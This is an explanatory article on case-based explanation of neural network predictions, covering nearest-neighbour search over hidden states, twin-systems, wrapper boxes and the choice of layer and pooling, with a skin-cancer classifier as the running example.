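# Explaining a model's predictions with similar cases found in its hidden states

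## How a predictor and a search for similar cases work together

A machine-learning system that explains its predictions with similar cases has two parts. The predictor, trained only to perform the main task well, produces the answer. A separate search then goes through a store of earlier examples with known answers and finds the few whose hidden states, the model's internal calculations, are closest to those of the new input. The system shows these examples beside the prediction to justify it.

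A doctor photographs a dark patch on a patient's back and uploads the picture to a classifier. The classifier outputs "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, and the screen shows three photographs of past patients' skin below it, each with its confirmed diagnosis. The doctor can now compare the new patch with three old ones, instead of having only a word and perhaps a percentage. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) built a very similar system in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*. They trained classifiers on three collections of magnified skin images, the largest with 16,691 pictures, and used them to retrieve labelled images resembling a new one.

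### Hidden states and the distances between them

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. The model in the example is a neural network, which transforms those numbers in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list by multiplying them by weights, adding up the results and usually applying a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs so that the final output matches the labels as often as possible. That output is a score for each diagnosis, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

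A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer between the input and the output computes for one photograph. Tschandl and colleagues started from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on more than a million pictures of everyday objects, and continued its training on skin images. Just before the output, this network computes 2,048 numbers per image. Some of them may rise when brown, net-like lines are visible, others when the picture contains groups of blue clods, but two lists can be compared without knowing what each number represents.

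Comparing them takes a measure of distance. Write $h$ for the hidden state of the new photograph, $h'$ for that of a stored one, and $n$ for the number of entries in each. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to $n$ dimensions:

$$d(h,h') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-h'_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores how long the two lists are, as arrows in space, and measures only whether they point the same way:

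$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{\sum_i h_i h'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i'^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two lists at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can change which stored case counts as nearest. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 2,048, and the new photograph's state were (3, 4). One stored case has the state (4, 3) and another has (6, 8). The Euclidean distances are about 1.4 and 5, so (4, 3) is nearer by that measure. The cosine similarities are 0.96 and 1, so (6, 8) is nearer by cosine, because it points the same way as (3, 4) and differs only in being twice as long. The same predictor with the same stored cases can therefore show a doctor different patients, depending on a setting that nobody in the clinic sees.

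Given a way to measure the distance between inputs, the k-nearest-neighbour rule stores all the labelled examples, finds the k closest to a new input, and predicts the most common label among them. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) note in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, that training takes almost no time because the method only stores the examples, but each prediction gets slower as the collection grows. They recommend choosing both k and the distance measure by testing different options on held-out data. In their example, which used small photographs of ten kinds of object, a k of about 7 worked best.

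A system that explains by similar cases retrieves those cases but does not take a vote among them. In the skin clinic, the procedure works as follows.

1. Developers train the classifier on labelled skin photographs, paying no attention to the search.
2. They freeze its weights, run every labelled photograph through it once more, and store the hidden state from one chosen layer together with the picture and its diagnosis. This store is the case base.
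3. The doctor's new photograph goes through the same network. A single pass yields the hidden state at the chosen layer and then the output, "melanoma".
4. The search computes the distance from the new hidden state to each stored one and sorts the results. With k = 3, the screen shows the top three pictures and their diagnoses.

The predictor doesn't use the case base. If the case base were deleted, the predictor would still output "melanoma" with the same probability. If the retrieved cases were also training data, they influenced the prediction by helping to set the weights, but so did thousands of other cases that the doctor never sees.

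The diagnoses under the pictures come from the case base, not from the classifier. In one experiment, Tschandl and colleagues took networks trained on three diagnoses and tested them on a collection with eight, so the networks could not output five of the eight. When the search drew its neighbours from the eight-diagnosis collection, the neighbours' labels still ranked the right diagnosis much better than the networks' own outputs did. Mean average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.368 with the neighbours' labels and 0.184 with the outputs for one network, and 0.403 and 0.198 for the other. The pictures shown under a prediction of "melanoma" may therefore carry a diagnosis that the classifier cannot output.

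Some of the "confirmed" diagnoses in the largest collection rested only on an expert's opinion, with no pathology result. The researchers kept those lesions out of the test set but left them in the training set, which also served as the case base.

### Why the search compares hidden states instead of pixels

Comparing the photographs directly, pixel by pixel, works badly, though it would be simpler than using the network. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies: one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel, and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance, although a person would easily see the covered parts and hardly notice the shift. Pixel distance is misleading in the same way for two photographs of one mole taken from slightly different angles.

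Distances between hidden states match human judgements of similarity modestly better than distances between pixels do. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They scored each distance measure by its agreement with the answers. Pixel distance reached 63.2%, and three networks trained to classify photographs reached between 67.0% and 68.9%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly a third to a half of the gap. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the useful distances depend on training as well as the layered design. The patches were tiny and had distortions such as blur and noise, so the result is weak evidence of how well these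 distances would match a dermatologist's judgement of whether two lesions look alike.

The evidence is more direct for skin images. Averaged over all three of their collections, Tschandl and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.667 between images with the same diagnosis and 0.601 between images with different ones. The average difference is small, but it matters more at the top of the ranking, which is the only part a search uses. To check this, they had the nearest images vote on the diagnosis, so four melanomas among the five nearest images gave a melanoma probability of 0.8. With 16 neighbours, the vote separated cancers from harmless lesions about as well as the network's own output. On the largest collection, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, was 0.852 for the vote and 0.847 for the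 network. The vote's area fell to 0.791 with only two neighbours, so a user who is shown three images sees only a small part of the information in the hidden states.

Any good image network might find pictures that look alike. The reason for using the predictor's own hidden states is a different one: everything after the chosen layer depends on the photograph only through that layer's numbers. (Some networks have connections that skip layers, but nothing skips the last hidden layer of ResNet-50.) If two photographs produce identical hidden states there, the network must give them identical outputs, however different they look. At the last hidden layer the argument extends to states that are merely close. The score for diagnosis $c$ is a weighted sum, $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant, and so

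$$|z_c(h) - z_c(h')| = |w_c \cdot (h-h')| \le \|w_c\|\, d(h,h')$$

where $\|w_c\|$ is the length of the list of weights. A small Euclidean distance forces the scores to be similar. This is the precise sense in which neighbours are cases that the predictor treats alike.

The guarantee that close hidden states produce close scores does not hold for cosine similarity. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as a perfect match, yet the weighted sum for the second is double that for the first. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, since two photographs can receive the same score from very different hidden states. Plain distance also counts all 2,048 numbers equally, while the output depends heavily on some and barely on others. Methods such as *NObSP* (2026) address this mismatch by comparing contributions to the prediction instead of raw states.

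### Where the idea came from

The idea began in medicine, before modern image networks. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed using a trained model as the distance measure for finding the training cases most similar to a new patient. They intended the method for decision trees as well as neural networks. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, report that the network predicted which pneumonia patients would die and that the search used the Euclidean distance between hidden-layer activations. They add that the 1999 paper contained no detailed results and no trial with users.

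In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) applied the idea to deep networks under the name "explanation by example". He noted that a network trained for a task already has hidden layers that can be used to find the k nearest neighbours of a new case. He gave the example of a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours, and compared the practice to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. He saw an advantage in explaining an opaque model after the fact, without reducing its accuracy.

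Keane and Kenny surveyed the scattered work on such pairs and defined the "twin-system", in which a neural network and a case-based reasoner (a program that handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones) run as separate modules on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the retrieved cases explain them. The search must also use some description of what the network has learned, or the cases would have nothing to do with the network. The definition excludes systems that use the retrieved cases to make the prediction. Keane and Kenny selected 379 papers from 1,102 search results, read 90 in full, and found 34 that met the definition, covering 21 distinct systems.

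A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, working in the same year as Caruana and colleagues, searched for similar cases using weighted inputs rather than hidden states. In one of their schemes, they set an input feature to zero, measured how much the network's prediction changed, and used the average change as that feature's weight in the search. This suits tables of named measurements, such as the semiconductor data they began with, better than photographs, where a fixed weight per pixel means little because a lesion can appear anywhere in the frame.

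Tschandl and colleagues had already applied the search over hidden states to skin images when Keane and Kenny remarked in their 2019 survey that nobody had actively pursued it. Tschandl and colleagues called it "content-based image retrieval", a phrase absent from the survey's search terms. Keane and Kenny also complained, with more justification, that fewer than five of the papers they examined had properly tested whether the cases helped anyone to understand the model.

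### Justifying a prediction and reporting how it arose

A doctor who asks why a classifier diagnosed melanoma may want reasons to believe the diagnosis, or she may want to know what in the photograph led the classifier to it. Keane and Kenny use the established terms "justification" for giving reasons why an answer is good and "transparency" for showing how the system reached it. Three past melanomas that look like the new patch are a justification, and the doctor could use them even if the classifier had reached its output in a quite different way.

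Similar cases from a separate search are a post-hoc explanation, because the search does not make the prediction and runs only afterwards. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the prediction. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, but the way it is produced does not guarantee this.

Suppose that doctors had laid a ruler beside most of the melanomas in the training photographs and beside few of the harmless moles. Training could then produce a classifier that relies on the ruler. For a new photograph with a ruler in it, the three nearest neighbours would be photographs with rulers, most of them melanomas. The search would have worked correctly, since the classifier does treat those cases like the new one. But a doctor looking at the skin would assume that the lesions were similar, because the search finds similar cases without identifying what makes them similar.

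Sometimes the similar cases make the cause of a mistake easy to guess. Keane and Kenny give the example of a network that reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The training images nearest to it look like sixes but are labeled "0", so the wrong labels probably caused the mistake. In the ruler case the pictures also contain the clue, but the doctor has to look at the edges to find it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, because the judge then acts on a reason that played no part in the prediction. Lipton had raised a similar worry about explanations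 that developers tune to satisfy their audience. He noted that people do this too, as when admissions officers credit "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

Checking an explanation's faithfulness is difficult because nobody can directly observe a model's reasons and compare the explanation with them. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and the tests can lead to different conclusions on different tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

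Even a search that follows the predictor closely does not protect people from the predictor's errors. A doctoral thesis on twin-systems, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), reports that its method for finding neighbours matched the underlying model more closely than the alternatives it tested, and that the cases made the model's misclassifications seem less incorrect to users. These findings are consistent because when a classifier wrongly outputs "melanoma" for a harmless mole, the stored cases nearest to it in the hidden states will often be real melanomas, and the doctor will see those pictures.

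## Deciding whether the similar cases explain, back up or make the prediction

A developer with a trained predictor and a case base has to decide how to use the similar cases. They can explain the predictor's predictions, replace a prediction when the predictor's confidence is low, or make every prediction by vote.

Using the similar cases to make the prediction, rather than only to explain it, can change the answer. Suppose the skin classifier gives a new photograph a 55% probability of melanoma and a 45% probability of a harmless mole, while four of the photograph's five nearest neighbours in the case base are harmless moles. The classifier would predict melanoma, but a majority vote of the neighbours would predict a harmless mole.

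If the similar cases only explain the prediction, the system can output "melanoma" even when four of the five photographs it shows the doctor are of harmless lesions. This design is the twin-system that Keane and Kenny defined.

In a fallback system, the neighbours decide whenever the predictor's confidence is below a threshold. Rajani, Krause and colleagues tested this arrangement on text in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020). The skin system would output "harmless mole" with a threshold of 60% and "melanoma" with a threshold of 50%.

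A neighbour classifier always outputs the label that wins the vote. Here it would output "harmless mole", even if the predictor assigned melanoma a 99% probability.

Up to 2019, researchers who combined neural networks with case retrieval mostly used the cases to make the prediction. Most of the papers that Keane and Kenny read in full but did not count as twin-systems used a network to compute features or weights for a case-based system, which then made the prediction.

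### What separating prediction from explanation gains

Keeping the search for similar cases separate from the prediction has several advantages, though a neighbour classifier shares some of them. The most obvious is that adding an explanation cannot make the predictions worse, because the search doesn't affect the output. This matters most where a vote among the similar cases would be less accurate than the predictor.

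*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) compares a vote among neighbours with an ordinary trained final layer, both using hidden states from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the vote classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, against 86.3% for the final layer. The gap grew to 12.5 points (58.8% against 71.3%) on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. On sketches, however, the vote was 2.2 points better.

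Separating the explanation from the prediction also lets a developer keep an existing model without retraining it, as does a neighbour classifier built on a frozen network. This is a reason to prefer either approach to a model designed from the start to be interpretable. Both need access to the hidden states, so neither works if the model's owner provides only its answers.

A more distinctive advantage is that developers can train the hidden states for the main task alone. A classifier that decides by cases may need hidden states trained for that purpose. Ye, Leake and colleagues tested one in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. It reached 68.8% accuracy when trained together with the network that computes the hidden states, but only 58.5% when attached to a frozen network trained for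 ordinary classification.

The explanation also comes in terms that users know. A dermatologist can judge a photograph of a mole but not the 1,307th number in a hidden state. But *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) points out that when each case has very many measurements, the neighbours may be too complex for people to interpret. A table with 300 blood measurements for each of five past patients would be an example. Neighbour classifiers share this strength and weakness because they show users the same kind of material.

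Developers can change the cases without retraining the model, but the effect depends on how the system uses them. Geirhos and colleagues added photographs from 64 new classes to the case base of their neighbour classifier. It then classified about 87% of new photographs from those classes correctly, and its accuracy on the original classes barely changed. In a twin-system, the same addition would change only the pictures shown to the user, because the predictor would still have just 1,000 possible outputs.

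After a photograph is deleted from the case base, it is no longer shown as a similar case or counted in the prediction, but if the network learned from it, its effect on the weights remains. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, avoided this by training a network only on abstract images generated by short computer programs. The real photographs were only in the case base, so deleting one removed it entirely.

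On ImageNet, a vote over these hidden states reached 37.9% accuracy, compared with 68.9% when using a network trained on ImageNet itself. The method lost much less accuracy on some medical images. On seven of ten standard collections, it matched or beat the best result in the paper that introduced them.

### What separation costs

The main drawback is that the two parts can disagree, as when "melanoma" appears above pictures of four harmless moles. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) measures this with label agreement, the share of test inputs on which the nearest neighbour's label equals the network's output. A doctor might take a disagreement as a useful warning, or she might conclude that the explanation is broken. The pictures don't show why the predictor chose melanoma.

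Even when the parts agree, the cases may not be the reason for the prediction. Ye and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin and co-authors, who argue that post-hoc explanations often misrepresent how a model works and can mislead users, so developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. A neighbour classifier partly meets this standard, because the cases that vote determine its output.

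However, a neighbour classifier explains only the last step of its prediction. It shows faithfully which cases produced the result, but not what made them similar, because the network that determines which cases are close is as opaque as before. For example, if the classifier that learned to rely on rulers in the photographs predicts by a vote of neighbours, the doctor sees the exact cases behind "melanoma" but still has to notice the rulers herself.

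### Wrapper boxes: how much accuracy a vote loses

If a vote were as accurate as the predictor, the strongest argument for separation would no longer hold. Su, Li and Lease (2023) tested the accuracy of such votes on text in *Wrapper Boxes*. A wrapper box is a simple, inspectable method that makes the final decision from a network's hidden states. They built one in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned a language model, which means that they continued its training on labelled examples of the task. They used three models with fewer than a billion parameters each: BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large.
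2. They ran every training text through the finished model once more and took the hidden states from the layer just before the output. A language model computes one hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word), so they averaged these to get a single list of numbers per text.
3. They fitted a simple method to these lists and let it classify new texts. The model's own output layer played no part.

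The main method was an equally weighted vote among the five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. The researchers also tried a decision tree, which groups texts by a series of threshold tests on the hidden state, and a method that forms two or three clusters and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster centre.

One dataset was ToxiGen, with 9,900 English statements that the language model GPT-3 generated and people rated for toxicity. About three in four were harmless. The other was e-SNLI, with roughly 569,000 pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives each fine-tuned model's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, when the neighbours' vote replaced the model's prediction.

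| Model | ToxiGen accuracy (%) | Change with vote | e-SNLI accuracy (%) | Change with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85 | +0.74 | 90.28 | +0.11 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77 | +0.96 | 91.75 | −0.77 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38 | 0.00 | 90.85 | −0.62 |

The largest gain, 0.96 points, is nine more correct answers on 940 test statements. Su and colleagues found none of the six differences statistically significant, but their test treated the two sets of predictions as independent samples, although both came from the same texts. A test that compared the two systems text by text would probably be more sensitive. The DeBERTa loss on e-SNLI was already close to the usual threshold (p = 0.054), so a small real loss on that task is plausible. The decision tree also stayed within one point of the models, while the clusters lost up to 2.8 points.

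The vote and the model can make different kinds of mistakes, which overall accuracy does not show. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, the vote raised fewer false alarms but caught only 68.3% of the toxic statements, compared with 73.9% for the model. A moderator whose priority is catching abuse would not treat the two as equivalent.

Similar accuracy also does not mean that the systems agree. DeBERTa made 162 errors on the 940 statements and the vote made 153. They could disagree on as few as nine statements, if all the vote's errors were also DeBERTa's, or as many as 315, if they had no errors in common. Su and colleagues say that a wrapper box does not try to imitate the model inside it. Its cases explain its own decisions, and showing them alongside DeBERTa's output is again a post-hoc explanation.

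The vote lost less here than on ImageNet, perhaps because this model was fine-tuned on the task's labels, while DINOv2 never saw the ImageNet labels. Fine-tuning pushes apart the hidden states of texts with different labels, so most neighbours share a label.

A 2024 revision added four larger language models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This time the researchers did no fine-tuning and compared the vote with the models' answers to an instruction that contained no examples. On ToxiGen, the models were right 55.6% to 71.7% of the time, and the votes based on their hidden states were right 77.2% to 82.0% of the time. On e-SNLI, the ranges were 48.0% to 71.0% for the models and 66.1% to 80.2% for the votes.

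These gains mostly reflect the value of labelled data, since the vote could use thousands of labelled examples and the models had none. Su and colleagues also found that comparing hidden states directly could severely reduce accuracy. They therefore trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, on the hidden states and searched for cases where it gave similar outputs. Two texts can receive nearly the same toxicity score and have nothing else in common, so cases found this way may help predict accurately but still be poor explanations.

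### Accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity

A complete explanation is possible when the neighbours determine the prediction, but the user still has to read it. Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. If $n$ cases determine a prediction and the user sees $m$ of them, the explanation is complete only when $m = n$. A larger $n$ generally improves accuracy, but a smaller $m$ makes the explanation easier to understand.

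Suppose the clinic's neighbour classifier uses five votes but the screen has room for only three pictures. From nearest to farthest, the five neighbours are a mole, a melanoma, a mole, a melanoma and a melanoma, so melanoma wins by three votes to two. The developers can do any of the following.

| Cases that vote | Cases the doctor sees | Output | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | All five | Melanoma | More to read |
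| All five | The nearest three: mole, melanoma, mole | Melanoma | The pictures favour the other answer |
| All five | The first, second and fourth: mole, melanoma, melanoma | Melanoma | A close case against the output is missing |
| The nearest three | The same three: mole, melanoma, mole | Mole | Fewer votes, and usually lower accuracy |

When space is short, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest cases whose majority matches the output, as in the third row. That avoids a confusing screen, but the doctor never learns that two of the three closest cases were harmless. For a possible cancer, hiding this seems worse than asking her to look at two more pictures.

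The problem arose with a ToxiGen statement saying that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. People had labelled it harmful, and the nearest training statement was also labelled harmful, but the vote classified it as benign. A user who saw only that training statement would have seen evidence against the system's answer.

When Geirhos and colleagues let the single nearest photograph decide the prediction on ImageNet, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 83.2% to 83.6% when several photographs voted, depending on how the votes were counted. One picture would then be a complete explanation of each prediction, but accuracy would be two to two and a half points lower.

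The number of cases a person can handle depends on the kind of case. Su and colleagues guess that people could manage three or five short posts, but that even one scientific paper might be overwhelming. They did not test this guess, or any benefit of wrapper boxes, with users.

In a twin-system, showing $m$ similar cases gives an incomplete explanation for any $m$ that fits on a screen, because the predictor's weights depend on the whole training set.

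### Newer hybrids of networks and neighbour search

Recent hybrids try to make votes more accurate or the set of voting cases smaller. Ye and colleagues built the vote into the network, so that training can adjust it. Each stored case $c$ has a learned radius $b_c$. If $d$ is the weighted distance from the new input to the case, the case's activation is

$$a_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{8\,(b_c - d)}{B} - 4\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

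where $B$ is the radius that all cases start with. At that starting radius, a case identical to the input has an activation of about 0.98, one at half the radius has 0.5, and one at the edge has about 0.02. The system multiplies each activation by a learned weight for the case, adds up the results for each class and outputs the class with the highest total. Very distant cases thus have almost no say, whereas an ordinary vote always counts the $k$ nearest, however far away they are.

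The jointly trained system's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 (68.8% against 68.9%) and on photographs of house numbers (86.7% against 87.5%). A plain vote over the ordinary network's hidden states reached 64.7% and 86.9%, so the jointly trained system did better than the vote only on CIFAR-10. The networks were small and weak by 2025 standards. The researchers also used the test data to decide when to stop training and which settings to report, which probably made the figures somewhat too high.

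Ye and colleagues also describe correct predictions in which the most strongly activated cases belonged to the wrong class, and several weaker cases together determined the result. A screen showing only the top three cases would then mislead the user, even though the system's cases do make the prediction.

*GraphNNK* (2026) reduces the number of cases. It classifies graphs (sets of points joined by links) by combining the labels of nearby training graphs, using weights that are never negative. It drops neighbours that add no new information to those already chosen. In the skin clinic, a similar method could replace five near-identical photographs with two that differ from each other, and both would actually contribute to the prediction.

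Another hybrid is more accurate but loses this openness. Geirhos and colleagues put the 50 nearest photographs and their labels into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that handles text and images, and asked it to label the new photograph. It was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% without the neighbours, and was more accurate than both the vote and the trained final layer. But nobody can see directly which of the 50 cases influenced the label, so the retrieved photographs are again a post-hoc explanation.

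### Two alternatives: prototypes and influence functions

Prototype networks have comparison with examples built into their design. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on these networks, describes the best-known design, ProtoPNet, from 2019. ProtoPNet divides an image into patches, computes a hidden state for each patch and compares these states with a set of learned prototypes, such as a certain kind of beak. The best match for each prototype gives a score, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the class.

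Training alternates between three steps: it trains the network and prototypes together, then moves each prototype to the hidden state of the closest real training patch, and finally refits the weights of the sum to the data. Unlike whole-image neighbours, the explanation can point to a part of the image. However, developers have to train a special network instead of using the one they have.

Building the similar cases into the model has had mixed results and has so far not guaranteed an explanation that people can use. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe matching the accuracy of opaque models as an unresolved challenge. Elhadri and colleagues report that some prototypes capture the background and that some networks give very high similarity scores to patches that look different to people. They add that a match does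 not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it, which is also true of neighbour classifiers. *Birds look like cars* (2025) warns that calling prototype networks interpretable may create a false sense of security.

Influence functions keep the ordinary predictor and ask a different question about it: how would this prediction change if a given training example had been absent? They estimate the answer without retraining. Write $L(z)$ for the predictor's loss on example $z$, a number that measures how wrong it is. When one of $N$ training examples, $z$, is removed, the loss on a test example $z_t$ changes by approximately

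$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters, and $H$ is a table of how those responses change, averaged over the training set. A large positive value means the example helped with this prediction. The example doesn't have to resemble the test case, so influence functions can find causes that a similarity search would miss. However, a doctor might not see why a picture was relevant.

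The exact calculation takes a very large amount of computation because the table $H$ has one row and one column per parameter. Su and colleagues say the running time is proportional to $Np^2 + p^3$ for $p$ parameters. ResNet-50, the network in the skin example, has about 25 million parameters, so $p^3$ is more than $10^{22}$. By contrast, comparing a new hidden state of 2,048 numbers with 16,691 stored ones takes about 34 million subtractions.

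Practical versions of the method use approximations, but Rajani and colleagues still found neighbour search about 300 times faster on datasets of fewer than 2,000 examples, and faster still on larger ones. The method is also an estimate based on mathematical assumptions that large networks do not meet, so Su and colleagues do not count it as faithful.

### Matching the arrangement to the need

A twin-system suits a clinic that already has a tested classifier and cannot accept any change in its outputs. The pictures are then for comparison, so the screen should give them a label such as "similar past cases". It would be inaccurate to write "diagnosed as melanoma because of these cases".

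A neighbour classifier is the better choice when someone must be able to identify the records behind a decision. For example, an applicant disputing a refusal may want to know which past cases would have to be removed to change the answer. It also suits tasks where new categories are added often. The number of neighbours that vote should be small enough for the user to see them all, if the classifier is still accurate enough with that number.

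Fallback makes sense when a predictor is usually reliable but has recognisable weak spots. Rajani and colleagues, for example, report gains of at most 3.5 points on whole test sets, but 6.4 points on one especially difficult kind of example. The cases make the prediction below the threshold and only accompany it above, so a user who isn't told which applies will misunderstand the cases' role in one situation or the other.

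Before choosing, a developer can compare the classifier's accuracy with that of a vote among the similar cases. This takes one pass of the labelled data through the frozen network and a count of the vote's correct predictions and each type of error on held-out cases. If the vote misses no more melanomas than the classifier does and raises no more false alarms, there is little reason to keep a separate classifier, since the similar cases can only accompany its decisions, not make them.

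## Building the search over hidden states

The clinic's search depends on seven settings: the layer that supplies the hidden states, the method for combining them when one input has many, the scaling of their entries, the distance measure, any extra weights, the stored cases, and the index that finds the nearest ones quickly. Changing any of these can change which past patients the search returns for the same prediction.

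### Which layer to search

Yadav and Chaudhuri compared layers by label agreement in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021). They used one network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a larger one for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They took 1,000 test images from each collection, spread evenly over the classes, and found the nearest training image to each by cosine distance.

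On MNIST, agreement rose from 0.962 at the first layer measured to 0.998 at the last. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.328 after the first layer to 0.756 after the main blocks, 0.877 after the step that averages over the image, and 0.881 at the final layer. Digits are so easy that almost any layer works, but early layers work badly for photographs. In the standard version of the CIFAR-10 network, the final layer only computes the ten class scores. The layer before it keeps far more information about each picture, and its agreement is lower by only four images in 1,000.

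Late layers reach high agreement by grouping inputs by class, but they discard detail that a person might care about. A layer that recorded only the predicted class would give nearly perfect agreement, yet the search could not choose among thousands of melanomas.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured this loss on six datasets of images, text and tables. With the original classes, the nearest training example by cosine similarity in the last hidden layer belonged to the predicted class 88.8% of the time, against 66.9% when they compared the raw inputs. They then merged the classes at random into two large ones and trained models to tell only those two apart, so that cats and lorries might count as the same thing. Was the nearest example to a cat still a cat? The last hidden layer found the right original class 63.6% of the time and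 the raw inputs 62.1%. Training had improved the match by 22 points on what the models had to report and by almost nothing on what they did not. (Joining the hidden states of every layer into one long list raised the figure to 73.8%.)

A search over the hidden states of a skin classifier that outputs only "cancer" or "harmless" could likewise return pictures of age spots for a photograph of a mole. The hidden states usually keep some of the finer distinctions, since the networks that Tschandl and colleagues trained on three diagnoses still helped to rank eight. A developer can check for lost detail by counting how often an image and its neighbours share a finer label than the one the classifier predicts.

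In large language models, the most useful layer is often in the middle. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. Some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, with average gains between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective, which for most of these models is predicting the next word. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes the same pattern in image networks trained on tasks such as colouring in grey photographs.

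These findings are compatible with the CIFAR-10 result. A classifier computes the output that the similar cases are meant to explain directly from its last hidden layer, whereas a language model uses its last layer to compute one word of a long answer. Skean and colleagues also measured how useful the states were for other tasks, not how closely they tracked the model's own output. With a middle layer, close hidden states are no longer guaranteed to produce similar scores. For a model fine-tuned to classify, it therefore makes sense to start with the last hidden layer and try an earlier one if users find the cases too coarse.

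Within one layer of a language model, the search can use the states after attention, which mixes in information from other words, or after the feed-forward step that follows, which processes each word separately. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that the last layer's states in GPT-2 Medium were more widely spread after attention (0.80) than after the feed-forward step (0.19), and it recommends searching the more widely spread states. When all the states lie close together, small differences decide which case ranks first.

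### Pooling: from many hidden states to one

ResNet-50 represents a photograph as a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers, then averages the grid into the single list of 2,048 numbers that the clinic stores. The average can show that blue clods appear somewhere in the lesion, but not where.

A language model leaves this step to the developer, who has to reduce the states of a text's $T$ tokens, $H_1$ to $H_T$, to one. The two usual ways are to keep the last token's state or to take the mean, as Su and colleagues did for their wrapper boxes:

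$$h_{\text{last}} = H_T, \qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Most large language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's state can depend on the whole text. But that state is also used to predict the next token. The mean of all the tokens' states covers the text more evenly, but one decisive sentence in a long document hardly changes the mean.

This choice affects which documents the search returns. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents by relevance to an output, including two that used last-token and mean-pooled states, across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Rankings based on the same kind of information agreed only moderately, and rankings based on different kinds, such as hidden states and shared keywords, agreed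 little.

The simplest method, searching with the last token's state at the final layer, performed poorly in every setting of a test with known answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, for example that a function with a made-up name always returns a certain value. Only the documents stating a fact could have taught it to the model, so a good search should return those documents. BM25, a long-established keyword search that gives rare words more weight, performed well, although the made-up names gave it an unusually easy clue.

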